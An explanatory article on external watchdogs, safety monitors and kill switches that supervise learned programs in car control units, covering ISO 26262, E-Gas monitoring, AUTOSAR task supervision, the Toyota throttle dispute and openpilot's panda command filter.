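# External watchdogs that can stop AI programs in vehicle control units

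## Why an AI program in a car needs an external watchdog

An external watchdog runs outside a computer program, checks how the program behaves and can stop it. In cars, trained models need one most, because nobody can fully verify in advance what a trained model will do. These models run on electronic control units (ECUs), onboard computers that each control one or more of the vehicle's functions, such as the engine, the brakes or driver assistance. Some modern cars have as many as 150 ECUs.

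An engine ECU, for example, reads sensors in real time and adjusts the supply of air and fuel, balancing power against consumption and emissions. Conventional software does most of this. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, describe how manufacturers still control combustion engines with maps, look-up tables that hold a setting for each operating point. Specialists fill in the tables through rounds of measurement and optimisation. This is slow, but afterwards an engineer can read the setting that the ECU will use from the table.

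An AI program has no such table. The term means any software on an ECU whose output comes from a trained model and affects what the vehicle does. The simplest kind is a virtual sensor, which estimates a quantity from other signals so that the car doesn't need a physical sensor. Mercedes-Benz put a neural network on a powertrain ECU to replace a piston pressure sensor, according to *Mercedes-Benz Simulates Hardware Sensors with Deep Neural Networks*, a page from MathWorks, which supplied the software tools. *AI Based Models as Virtual Sensors to Replace Real Sensors* (Chouhan, Bulandani and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same approach for the torque and a temperature of a 125cc engine, with the aim of lowering the cost per vehicle. ETAS (2026), which sells a tool for converting such models into ECU code, states that Bosch uses the tool widely in series products. This is a vendor's claim,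 but it is consistent with the other two sources.

Unlike a sensor, a controller produces output that sets something in motion. Kampmeier and colleagues trained a network to adjust a diesel engine's air mass setpoint, the target for how much air enters the combustion chamber on each stroke. If the target is too low, the engine makes soot and loses power. If it is too high, the turbocharger can overboost and nitrogen oxide emissions rise. The network ran on an add-on computer beside the ECU and could only add a small correction to the existing setpoint. The team finally wrote the corrections into the ordinary map and left the network out, since engineers find it hard to trace a network's strategy during operation. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem when a function fits in a table.

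A lookup table cannot replace a neural network that takes in camera images. In *TEACar* (2026), a project around a small open-source test car, engineers trained three neural networks to steer, each of which took a single image and returned a single steering command. No engineer could write out a table with a row for every possible image, so the network has to stay in the car.

### Why ordinary safety engineering falls short

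The main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles is ISO 26262. Engineers who follow it use the V-model: they specify what a component must do, refine the specification step by step down to code, and then verify each step against the one above. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) pointed out that a trained model breaks this process at the first step, because a set of training examples, which is always incomplete, replaces the specification. A complete specification may not even be possible for some tasks, such as recognizing pedestrians, because nobody has a full rule for what counts as one.

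Salay and colleagues then assessed each software technique in the standard. Of the 34 that apply to individual software units, about 40% did not apply to machine learning at all. One of these is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which is useful for ordinary programs but irrelevant to a neural network. Their count covers the first edition of the standard, from 2011. A second edition followed in 2018, and a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, now supplements it, but the underlying difficulty remains. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that instructions determine the behaviour of classical software, while data determine the behaviour of a learned component. A reviewer can check the code that multiplies a network's numbers together, find no errors, and still not know which way the car will turn. Inspecting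 the numbers helps little, because a deep network may have hundreds of millions of them (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*), and none has a meaning that a person can read.

Testing reduces uncertainty about an AI program's behavior but does not remove it. Tests only estimate the error rate, and the cases that matter most for safety are often the rarest in the data.

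The other option is mathematical proof, which partly works for small networks. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), a team that included Bosch engineers tested a simple network that estimates how much fuel an injector delivers. Worst-case disturbances of 1% to one sensor's data and 0.1% to another's raised the network's mean relative error from 6.6% to 43.8%, though the team acknowledged that a real engine may never produce such disturbances. They then retrained the network with a method that provides guarantees. The new version had a test error of 3% and, at two injection quantities, a proven worst-case error of at most 10.69%.

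*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls learned components "inherently unverifiable". That is fair for a network that drives from camera images, but too strong for a small virtual sensor. The paper notes that the proof techniques are computationally expensive and do not scale to the large networks in current driving software. Even the fuel sensor's guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance that the engineers wrote into it, so something has to check the program while the car is running.

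### A check on timing and a check on content

The oldest kind of check is the watchdog timer. The timer counts down, and a program that is running normally restarts it at regular intervals, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and resets the computer or disables its outputs. Some timers also react to a kick that comes too early. The timer does not check what the program has computed.

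A safety monitor is a simpler program or chip that compares the AI program's behaviour with set limits. These limits define the acceptable envelope, the range of outputs or vehicle states within which the AI program may keep control.

Suppose a neural network steers a car along a straight motorway at 120 km/h and must send a command every 20 milliseconds. It mistakes a strip of fresh tar for a lane marking and commands a hard left turn. The command arrives on time and in the right format, so the program resets the watchdog timer as usual and the timer does not detect the error. A safety monitor that limits how far the wheels may turn at that speed should reject the command before it reaches the steering motor.

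*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car from October of that year. Its neural network ran on a separate computer and sent commands over Wi-Fi, with a typical delay of about 60 milliseconds between camera and wheels. When the wireless link faltered, a watchdog in the car's firmware held the last safe command. The car completed twelve autonomous sessions without a collision or a manual intervention. However, the watchdog protected only against late commands. If the network had sent a bad command on time, a person with a gamepad would have had to intervene.

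A car needs both checks because a monitor that waits for outputs may not react if the program freezes and stops producing them. "External watchdog" means either check or both, as long as they run outside the AI program and can stop it.

### One program acts, another checks

In most designs, a complex program, usually a learned one, proposes an action, and a simple program checks the proposal and often the state of the car. If the proposal lies within the envelope, it goes to the actuators. If not, the simple program uses a kill switch, which may block the AI program's messages, cut power to an actuator or reset a processor. A fallback controller, either a plainer program or the driver, then takes over.

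*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal of pairing a complex AI program with a simple monitor. Engineers can place the safety requirements on the monitor, which they know how to build and verify to a high standard, and leave the AI program to provide performance. According to the paper, this works only if the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the AI program. Otherwise the AI program is still partly responsible for safety, and engineers again face the problem of verifying it.

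A limit on steering angle catches a sudden swerve but not a slow drift into the next lane, in which each command looks ordinary. To catch the drift, a monitor has to know where the lane is, and finding lanes in camera images is the sort of task engineers adopted neural networks for. Bansal and colleagues write that safety standards bar a safety layer from relying on unverifiable learned information such as lane boundaries, and much of their work consists of proving conditions under which it could do so safely. An earlier design that they build on uses a classical algorithm on lidar data (distance measurements by laser) instead. The algorithm provably detects any obstacle above a certain height, and that height increases with distance. The design can respond only with a full stop, so the car may brake even when the learned program was right.

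A watchdog will repeatedly make two kinds of error. A missed fault is dangerous behaviour that it fails to detect in time, and a false stop is an intervention when the AI program was behaving safely. Tighter limits generally reduce missed faults but increase false stops.

A checker that shares its processor, power supply or input data with the AI program may fail in the same way and miss the fault, which is another reason to keep the two separate. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, illustrates the problem with a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors fail in the same way, the difference stays small and the system detects nothing.

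Engineers use many names for this arrangement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call it "Doer/Checker/Fallback". Skoglund and colleagues call it "actuator/monitor", where "actuator" means the complex program, not a motor or valve. They add that people who work on AI speak of a "safety cage" or "safety envelope". In control engineering, the pattern goes back to computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which switches from a high-performance controller to a simple, verified one. The broader term is "runtime assurance".

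Henriksson and colleagues use the term "supervisor" for a different kind of check, which flags input images unlike the training data. A "safe track" without machine learning then takes over. The supervisor could therefore accept a wrong answer about a familiar image or reject a correct answer about an unfamiliar one. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines the two approaches, with one monitor for incorrect behaviour and another for unfamiliar scenes.

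"Kill-switch watchdog" describes all this but is not a standard term. The kill switch here is inside the car and stops one program. It differs from systems that remotely disable a whole vehicle and from the proposals for shutting down AI in data centres discussed in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

### Where to stop, how strictly and how fast

Stopping the program is useful only if the car then reaches what ISO 26262 calls a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines this as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) gives two examples, a successful handover to the driver of a partly automated car and a stop in a safe location. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state.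 Some functions cannot reach a safe state simply by switching off, and engineers call a system that must keep working after a failure fail-operational.

How carefully engineers must build the watchdog depends on its automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. For each hazardous event, they rate the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (how well the people involved could still avoid the harm), then use these ratings to assign a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level determines which methods the standard recommends. For example, the 2011 edition, which Salay and colleagues examined, highly recommends a redundant parallel program for error handling only at level D. The level applies to the requirement, so if the watchdog alone must prevent a violent swerve, it must meet the full level for that hazard.

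The fault-tolerant time interval sets the deadline. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, cite the definition in ISO 26262: the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. A watchdog has to do two things within that time, and *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out the rule:

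detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Reaction time ends when the system has entered the safe state. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) gives a realistic deadline in its safety goals for a highly automated BMW driving system then in road testing. The system had to activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure, at ASIL D. A car at 130 km/h covers about seven metres in that time.

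Consider a hypothetical monitor that checks one command every 20 milliseconds and waits for three bad commands in a row, so that a single glitch doesn't cause a false stop. If a fault begins just after a check, detection takes up to 60 milliseconds. Switching to the fallback takes another 100, for a total of 160 milliseconds, which is within the 200-millisecond limit. If the monitor waits for six bad commands instead, detection takes up to 120 milliseconds and the total rises to 220, which exceeds the limit. A watchdog timer with a half-second timeout would exceed it before the switch to the fallback began. A human would also be too slow, since drivers generally start to correct a steering fault about 250 milliseconds after it appears.

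Components also add delays. A Texas Instruments (2024) safety manual for microcontrollers distinguishes hardware checks that are always on from those that the application software runs periodically. For periodic checks, the wait until the next run counts towards detection time. The deadline is also inexact because, according to Jones and colleagues, engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs but commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event starts. Jones and colleagues propose a collision hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, with the hazard starting when the score crosses a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

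## The electronic throttle and its three layers of monitoring

In the 1990s, well before neural networks ran on ECUs, carmakers first had to guard against a computer that could accelerate a car by itself. Until then, a steel cable usually linked the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the flap that lets air into the engine. An electronic throttle replaces the cable with sensors on the pedal, an engine ECU and a small motor that turns the flap. The ECU can therefore combine the driver's request with requests from the cruise control, the gearbox and the stability control. But a fault in the ECU can also open the throttle while the driver's foot is off the pedal.

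German carmakers responded with the E-Gas monitoring concept, named after the German shorthand for an electronic throttle. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's blog summarising the working group's document, Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared how they monitored their engines and found the systems almost alike. They agreed on a common version that other carmakers and suppliers could use without legal or patent worries. The concept has since spread beyond engines, and *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) describes its requirements as the state of the art for other vehicle functions too.

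The document sets out 17 principles, starting with the protection of life. The monitoring has to be simple, robust and as independent as possible of how the driver reacts. A single fault must lead to a reaction that people can control, even if an earlier fault has gone unnoticed. The ECU may stop the engine only when no other controllable reaction is available.

### A function, a second calculation and an outside chip

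Level 1 is the engine function. It reads the pedal, calculates the torque, or turning force, the engine should deliver, and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition to match. Level 2 is separate software that calculates the most torque the engine may deliver and compares this limit with the torque it is delivering. Level 3 tests the processor that runs both levels, with the help of a separate monitoring unit. Texas Instruments (2023) describes the same levels in a safety manual for a family of microcontrollers. It calls the architecture well trusted and suggests it for other applications if it fits their time limits and operating environment.

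*Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011), a Porsche patent, describes how Level 2 compares two torque values. The software derives a maximum acceptable torque from the driver's request and estimates the actual torque from the engine's operating variables. Suppose the driver holds the pedal lightly at 2,000 revolutions per minute, and Level 2 calculates a limit of 80 newton metres, including a margin. A memory error in Level 1 then opens the throttle wide. Level 2 now uses the airflow, engine speed and ignition timing to estimate an actual torque of 150 newton metres, nearly twice the limit.

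Level 2 shouldn't react instantly. When a driver lifts off the pedal quickly, the air already in the intake keeps the torque up for a moment, so an instant reaction would cause a false stop. Level 2 might wait 200 milliseconds to see whether the excess torque persists. The E-Gas principles provide for this with two stages, "assumed defect" and "confirmed defect", and engineers define a reaction for each.

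Once Level 2 confirms the fault, it cuts the current to the throttle motor. Springs then pull the flap to a slightly open position, which gives the engine enough air for the car to drive slowly to the roadside. The ECU may also cut the fuel above a set engine speed. The fallback controller is therefore a spring and a crude engine-speed limit, with the driver still steering and braking.

Level 2 reacts only to excess torque, because a runaway engine can kill. If the engine delivers 30 newton metres when the driver has asked for 60, Level 2 does nothing, since a weak engine is usually just an annoyance. Ignoring low torque keeps the software small and avoids the false stops that checking for it would cause.

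Levels 1 and 2 usually share a processor, however, and a broken processor can corrupt both. Level 3 guards against this. *Method of controlling an internal combustion engine*, another patent, splits Level 3 between the main processor and a second one. The second processor, or a simpler chip in its place, sends test questions to the main processor and checks the answers. If they are wrong, it can switch off the power stage, the circuit that feeds the throttle motor, without relying on the main processor. The principles require the ECU to test these shutoff paths in every driving cycle, because a broken switch could otherwise go unnoticed for years, until it was needed.

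Level 2 can miss a fault if the signals it receives are wrong. *Method and arrangement for controlling an internal combustion engine*, a Bosch patent, deals with a fault in the measurement of how much air is filling the cylinders. If that reading is too low, the calculated torque is too low as well, and Level 2 does not detect that the engine is producing too much torque. When such a fault is suspected, the patented method switches to a second monitoring function. Level 2 would have the same weakness if a carmaker fed it signals from a neural virtual sensor of the kind now used to estimate engine torque. The check would then depend on an AI program, and engineers would have to show how wrong its estimate could be.

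Whether Level 3 still needs a separate chip is debated. *Efficient application of multicore processors* examines whether modern safety-certified microcontrollers with several cores and built-in checking circuits could replace the established three levels. Two cores that run the same instructions and compare results can catch a calculation error almost at once. However, they may share a power supply and a clock, so one fault could affect both, and Texas Instruments tells designers to consider such common failures when they rely on comparisons inside the chip. An external unit with its own supply and clock protects better against these failures but adds another part.

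Engineers are also beginning to use the layered design for automated driving. dSPACE, which makes computers for prototype vehicles, offers a three-layer safety concept based on E-Gas in a product for testing driver assistance and autonomous driving on real roads. The first layer runs the control algorithm as if there were no safety functions, so engineers can replace the algorithm often without rebuilding the layers that check it.

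### Timeout, window, and question and answer

A timeout watchdog is the simplest kind of watchdog timer. For example, a program might run every 10 milliseconds and kick the watchdog at the end of each run, with the timer set to 50 milliseconds. If the program freezes 3 milliseconds after a kick, the timer runs out 47 milliseconds later and resets the processor. The watchdog catches crashes, endless loops and any overload that delays the kick past 50 milliseconds.

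The timer does not detect a program that kicks it too often. For example, a corrupted instruction could trap the program in a short loop that contains the kick. If the kick then arrives every 0.2 milliseconds, the timer never runs out, even though the engine calculation has stopped. The timer also misses a program that has slowed down but still finishes within the limit.

A window watchdog rejects early kicks as well as late ones. For the same program, engineers might accept a kick only between 8 and 12 milliseconds after the previous one. The short loop then fails on its first pass, at 0.2 milliseconds. A program that slows to one run every 15 milliseconds fails at 12 milliseconds. The timeout watchdog would have let it continue at two-thirds speed indefinitely. The narrower window makes false stops more likely, since a harmless burst of other work could delay a kick to 13 milliseconds.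 The window watchdog still cannot detect a program that skips its calculation, waits, and kicks on time.

Both types work best with their own clock. If the processor's clock drops to half speed and the watchdog shares it, the 10-millisecond program takes 20 milliseconds, but the 12-millisecond limit stretches to 24, so the watchdog does not trip. Placing the timer outside the computer also helps because an external watchdog can respond even when the whole machine locks up, according to guidance from CentOS, a Linux project.

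A question-and-answer watchdog, the type that suits Level 3, makes the processor prove that it can still calculate. One cycle could run as follows:

1. At 0 milliseconds, the monitoring chip sends a question, for example the number 7.
2. The processor puts the number through a set of test calculations. It also collects a marker at each step of the Level 2 software, and combines everything into one answer.
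3. The chip compares this with the correct answer for 7, and accepts it only if it arrives between 12 and 16 milliseconds.
4. At 20 milliseconds, the chip sends a different number.

The chip might be set to cut the throttle's power stage after three failures in a row. In that case, if the processor's multiplication circuit breaks just after a correct answer at 14 milliseconds, wrong answers arrive at 34, 54 and 74 milliseconds. The chip then cuts the power 60 milliseconds after the fault. A timeout or window watchdog might never act, because the program is still running on schedule.

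The question-and-answer exchange also catches a processor that repeats an old answer, because the question has changed, and software that skips part of the Level 2 check, because a marker is missing. The processor can test the chip by deliberately giving a wrong answer and checking whether the chip's failure count rises. The exchange does not detect errors that the test calculations do not exercise, false sensor readings, or mistakes in the Level 2 formula itself, which a working processor will execute as written. The chip needs no engine-specific logic, so it can be a small, well-tested part, and the E-Gas principles expressly allow for a dedicated circuit.

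### Supervising each task

An engine ECU runs many programs, called tasks, that take turns on the processor, so one kick doesn't show that all of them are working. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises ECU software, addresses this in its *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), which defines a module between the tasks and the hardware timer. Programmers place checkpoints in each task, and the task reports when it reaches one. The Watchdog Manager keeps the hardware watchdog from timing out only while these reports are as expected. A 2010 release added two of the module's three forms of supervision, deadline and logical, along with support for window watchdogs.

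Alive supervision counts how many times a task reports in a fixed period. A throttle task that runs every 10 milliseconds should report five times in 50 milliseconds, and engineers might also accept four or six. Suppose it reports at 5, 15, 25 and 35 milliseconds and then stops running. The count at 50 milliseconds is four, which passes. The count at 100 milliseconds is zero, so the Watchdog Manager detects the failure 65 milliseconds after the last report.

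Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints. If the torque comparison normally takes 2 milliseconds, engineers might allow between 1 and 3. A run of 5 milliseconds fails, and so does one of 0.1, which suggests that the program skipped something. The module checks the time only when the task reaches the second checkpoint, so deadline supervision alone can't detect a task that never gets there. Engineers therefore combine it with alive supervision.

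Logical supervision checks the order in which the task's steps run. The task might have to read the pedal, calculate the limit, compare the torque and then report the result. If a corrupted jump takes it straight from reading the pedal to reporting, the Watchdog Manager detects a transition the programmers did not allow, even if the timing looks normal.

The response depends on the fault. Engineers can let a task miss a few alive counts before the module treats it as failed. The module can request a restart of one group of programs, reset the whole processor, or stop kicking the hardware watchdog so that its timer runs out and triggers a reset. The last option matters because the Watchdog Manager runs on the same processor as the tasks it supervises and may fail with that processor. AUTOSAR's overview of safety measures covers both timing monitoring and memory partitioning, which keeps one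 program from overwriting another's data.

A typical neural network performs the same operations in the same order for every image, and takes about the same time. A wrong answer is therefore as likely as a right one to pass alive, deadline and logical supervision.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

In the late 2000s, a growing number of American drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked NASA engineers to help examine the electronic throttle, and both agencies published their findings in February 2011. Michael Kirsch, the principal engineer at the NASA centre that did the work, said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement that the team had found no sign of an electronic fault behind the large unintended accelerations. The two causes the agencies had confirmed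 were mechanical. Some accelerator pedals stuck, and others became trapped, for instance under a floor mat. NHTSA had also read the data recorders of dozens of crashed cars, and most showed no braking before the impact, which suggested that some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

In addition to car tests, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* covers the throttle's functional areas, its fail-safes and a series of hypothetical faults. The software appendix describes mathematical models of the code, including the part that handles the accelerator pedal. NASA acknowledged that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the lack of proof that the electronics were at fault did not rule them out as a cause.

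Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that investigates vehicle defects, complained that NHTSA had made it "extremely difficult" for any independent expert to retrace the reasoning behind the agencies' result. The National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* found that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation. It also examined whether NHTSA's older criteria for such cases still suited cars with electronic throttles.

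A jury then heard evidence about the software in a case over a 2007 crash in Oklahoma. The crash injured Jean Bookout, who was driving a 2005 Camry, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists Toyota companies and the parts maker Aisan Industry as defendants. Philip Koopman, a specialist in embedded software safety at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the plaintiffs that the throttle's design fell short of accepted safety practice. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined the source code, described the watchdog in detail.

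According to Barr, the Camry's throttle computer ran 24 tasks that were all meant to run all the time, and its operating system kept a list in memory of which tasks were active. If a software bug or an electrical disturbance flipped a single bit in that list, one task could stop while the other 23 carried on. One of the tasks calculated the throttle angle and also ran many of the fail-safes. Barr argued that if this task stopped, the throttle could stay open with nothing left in that program to detect the fault.

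The watchdog should have caught this, but Barr testified that it could not detect the death of most tasks. At fixed intervals, a hardware timer started the routine that kicked the watchdog, whatever the tasks were doing. The kicks therefore showed only that the timer was running and that the processor could still respond to it. Barr also showed the result of a test in which a car accelerated past 90 miles per hour after a task died.

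Toyota's ECU had a second chip that ran its own checks. By Barr's account, one of these checks could cut the throttle after a task death, but only if the brake signal changed. A driver who was already braking when the task died might have had to release the brake first, which few people would do in a runaway car. Barr added that NASA had wrongly assumed the computer's main memory could correct flipped bits.

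Toyota denied that the software was to blame and argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Its strongest point was that nobody had found a flipped bit or a dead task in Bookout's car. The plaintiffs replied that nobody could have, since a restart clears the memory. The jury sided with the plaintiffs in October 2013 and awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

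NASA and NHTSA looked for evidence that electronics had caused the reported accelerations and found none. Barr and Koopman asked a partly different question, whether the safeguards would have worked if the software had failed, and made a good case that in one respect they would not. A civil verdict does not settle what happened in that car. The criticism of the watchdog holds whether or not a task ever died on the road, because a kick from a timer routine does not show that the tasks are running.

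Alive supervision of the throttle task would have closed this gap with few extra resources. A torque check could also have helped if it ran outside the task it was checking. Neither would have helped a driver who pressed the accelerator by mistake, because high torque is permissible when that pedal is pressed to the floor.

### Why torque is easy to check

The torque check doesn't depend on how Level 1 reaches its answer. Engineers could put a neural network there, such as one that trims a diesel engine's air supply, and Level 2 would still compare the resulting torque with the same limit. This works because the software calculates the limit independently of Level 1. It uses the pedal position, which shows directly what the driver wants, and a few other signals, such as the engine speed and any requests from the cruise control or gearbox. The calculation is based on known physics and fits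 in a few pages of code.

Signals from other computers are a weak point in this monitoring. Under the E-Gas principles, the ECU that sends a torque request is responsible for its content, while the engine ECU checks that the message is recent and arrived intact. This division is sensible for conventional programs. However, if a camera-based AI program requests hard acceleration towards a stationary lorry, the request may be recent and intact but wrong, and the engine's monitoring will treat it as part of the permissible torque.

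Steering from camera images has no independent reference comparable to the pedal. A program that calculated the correct steering angle for comparison would have to find the lane, which is the task the network already performs, so engineers who build monitors for camera networks mostly look for indirect signs of trouble. Unlike torque, steering also has no direction in which an error is always harmless.

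The set of acceptable commands is also shaped differently for steering than for torque. Torque has a single upper limit, and everything below it is allowed. At a motorway exit, a car can safely go straight on or steer gently right to leave, but a command halfway between the two takes it into the divider.

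## The panda board that filters openpilot's commands

openpilot is a driver-assistance program that steers, accelerates and brakes more than 300 models of car. Its developers do not try to work out whether each steering command is the right one. Instead, a separate chip called the panda limits how hard and how suddenly the program may act, and the driver has to catch any mistake that fits within the limits.

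comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, sells a small device with cameras that owners mount on the windscreen. A cable harness connects it to the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's ECUs exchange messages. According to *opendbc*, the guide to comma.ai's code for controlling cars, most cars since 2016 accept steering, accelerator and brake commands over this wiring because their factory lane keeping and cruise control depend on it. openpilot replaces the factory system's commands with its own. In July 2025, comma.ai reported about 20,000 users.

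openpilot is a Level 2 system, which means that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. In earlier versions, a neural network predicted the path a human would take, and a hand-written planner worked out how to follow it. With *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai finished removing that planner from steering, so the network now proposes the steering action itself. Speed depends on the mode. In "Chill" mode, hand-written rules still govern how the car follows the one ahead, while in "Experimental" mode the network controls speed too.

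For *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai trained the driving network entirely inside a second neural network that simulates road video. openpilot still estimates where the lane lines are, but only to draw them on a screen. The program has no intermediate step that an engineer could inspect to find the car's intended position in the lane.

### From power-up to a steering command

The panda runs on its own STM32 microcontroller, a small processor separate from the device's main computer. It stays awake while the car is parked and starts the main computer when it detects the ignition. The separation protects against a software crash, but the two chips share a housing in the current model, the comma four, so a hot windscreen or a loose connector could affect both.

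Every command from openpilot has to pass through the panda, which starts in silent mode and puts nothing on the CAN bus. To send anything, the main computer must first select a safety mode, a set of rules for a particular family of cars. comma.ai's code has separate modes for Toyota, Ford, Tesla and other makes, and openpilot identifies the car from the firmware versions of its ECUs. Another mode, for development work, lets every message through. comma.ai disables this mode in release firmware, which prevents openpilot from selecting it and sending commands without limits. Anyone who wants the mode has to compile and install their own firmware.

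After a mode is selected, openpilot still can't drive until a variable on the panda called "controls_allowed", initially off, is switched on. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older comma.ai blog post, the variable switches on when the driver turns on cruise control and off when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake must always switch it off immediately. The panda reads these events from the car's own messages, so a fault in openpilot can't stop it from detecting a brake press.

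openpilot might still get round this by imitating the driver, since in some cars the cruise control buttons are also just messages on the bus. comma.ai tests for this. In its Hyundai test file, *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, the test switches controls_allowed off, sends false presses of the "resume" and "set" buttons, and fails unless the panda's code refuses both.

Pressing the accelerator originally ended openpilot's control, as pressing the brake does. Drivers can now choose to keep openpilot engaged while they accelerate, and the panda then blocks openpilot's acceleration and braking commands until they release the pedal.

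Once controls_allowed is on, the panda checks the content of each command. In one car that comma.ai decoded, the steering command is message number 228. Its five bytes hold a torque value between −3,840 and 3,840, a flag that requests the torque, a counter and a checksum for detecting corrupted data. For cars that take torque commands, the panda limits the torque and how quickly it may change. Other cars, such as Teslas, take a steering angle, so the panda limits the angle. The requirements comma.ai published in 2018 limit acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s².

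When a command exceeds the limit, the panda drops the whole message rather than trimming the command, so the car receives nothing. This kill switch doesn't cut power or reset a processor. It can act on individual messages, so a single blocked command doesn't have to end the session.

The last check is on timing. The main computer regularly sends the panda a heartbeat, a short message that shows it is still running. If the heartbeat stops for a few seconds, the panda returns to silent mode. This is a timeout watchdog of the kind used on engine ECUs, and a few seconds is slow compared with the 200 milliseconds that BMW's engineers allowed for activating a fallback. But a dead computer sends no commands, so the panda has nothing dangerous to block during the delay. The car's steering ECU has to detect that the commands have stopped and release the wheel. Silent mode prevents a computer that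 recovers from resuming control under its old permission.

A car's power steering motor can be stronger than the driver. comma.ai acknowledges that power steering calls for ASIL D and that the panda's microcontroller has no such rating. openpilot therefore steers using only the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance, because the steering ECU applies its own torque limits to them.

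comma.ai's engineers tested a Prius without those limits on a closed airstrip. Some cars accept far stronger steering commands at low speed so that they can park themselves, and hobbyists had tried to get the same strength on the road by sending the steering ECU a false speed. When the engineers did this in the Prius and injected bad commands, one of them thought the car would flip. That engineer concluded that no outside filter could make the trick safe, partly because the filter would rely on a steering angle sensor that was not designed for safety-critical use. The panda adds a second limit to the carmaker's, and comma.ai does not present it as a replacement.

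### Where the 0.9 seconds comes from

comma.ai's current documentation, *Safety*, sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. For the second, comma.ai follows ISO 11270, a standard for lane keeping assistance, and ISO 15622, a standard for adaptive cruise control. It sums up the steering limit in one figure: at maximum actuation, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways.

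This figure can be turned into an acceleration. A car that starts with no sideways speed and accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* covers a distance *d* in time *t*:

d = ½ × a × t²

a = 2d / t² = (2 × 1) / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

That is about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, which passengers would feel as a firm bend but is well within a tyre's grip on a dry road. The calculation assumes that the full acceleration begins at once. The lane keeping standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), gives example limits of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car moving sideways at these limits takes 0.6 seconds to reach full acceleration, moves 18 centimetres in that time, and passes the 1-metre mark after about 1.1 seconds. A car that jumped straight to 3 m/s² would get there in about 0.8 seconds, so comma.ai's figure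 lies between the two.

A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 2.5 m/s², it touches the line after a little over 0.8 seconds. After 250 milliseconds it has moved only 8 centimetres. If the driver then steers back just as hard, the car stops drifting after another 250 milliseconds, about 15 centimetres off its path. The limits therefore give a driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road ample time to correct.

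The steering angle that produces 2.5 m/s² depends heavily on speed. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared divided by the radius of the curve, so the tightest curve within the limit has a radius of about 360 metres at 108 km/h. At 54 km/h the radius is 90 metres, and the front wheels may turn about four times as far. A fixed limit on angle would be too loose at high speed or too tight in town. In June 2025, comma.ai redesigned the Tesla angle check in *openpilot 0.9.9* so that the maximum sideways acceleration and jerk stay the same at all speeds, and it planned to move its other angle-controlled cars to the same scheme.

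The limit also blocks some correct steering. On an exit ramp with a radius of 50 metres, a car needs about 2.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration at 40 km/h and almost 3.9 m/s² at 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a program held to 2.5 m/s² runs wide even if the network has read the road correctly, and the driver has to add the missing steering. comma.ai lists sharp curves among openpilot's *Limitations* for this reason.

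The standard also may not fit openpilot. In its plans for a new edition, ISO describes lane keeping assistance as support for manual driving, as opposed to automation that relieves the driver of steering for long stretches, which openpilot provides. A limit that gives enough time to react to a driver who is already steering may give too little to one who has not steered for an hour.

### Is doing nothing always safe?

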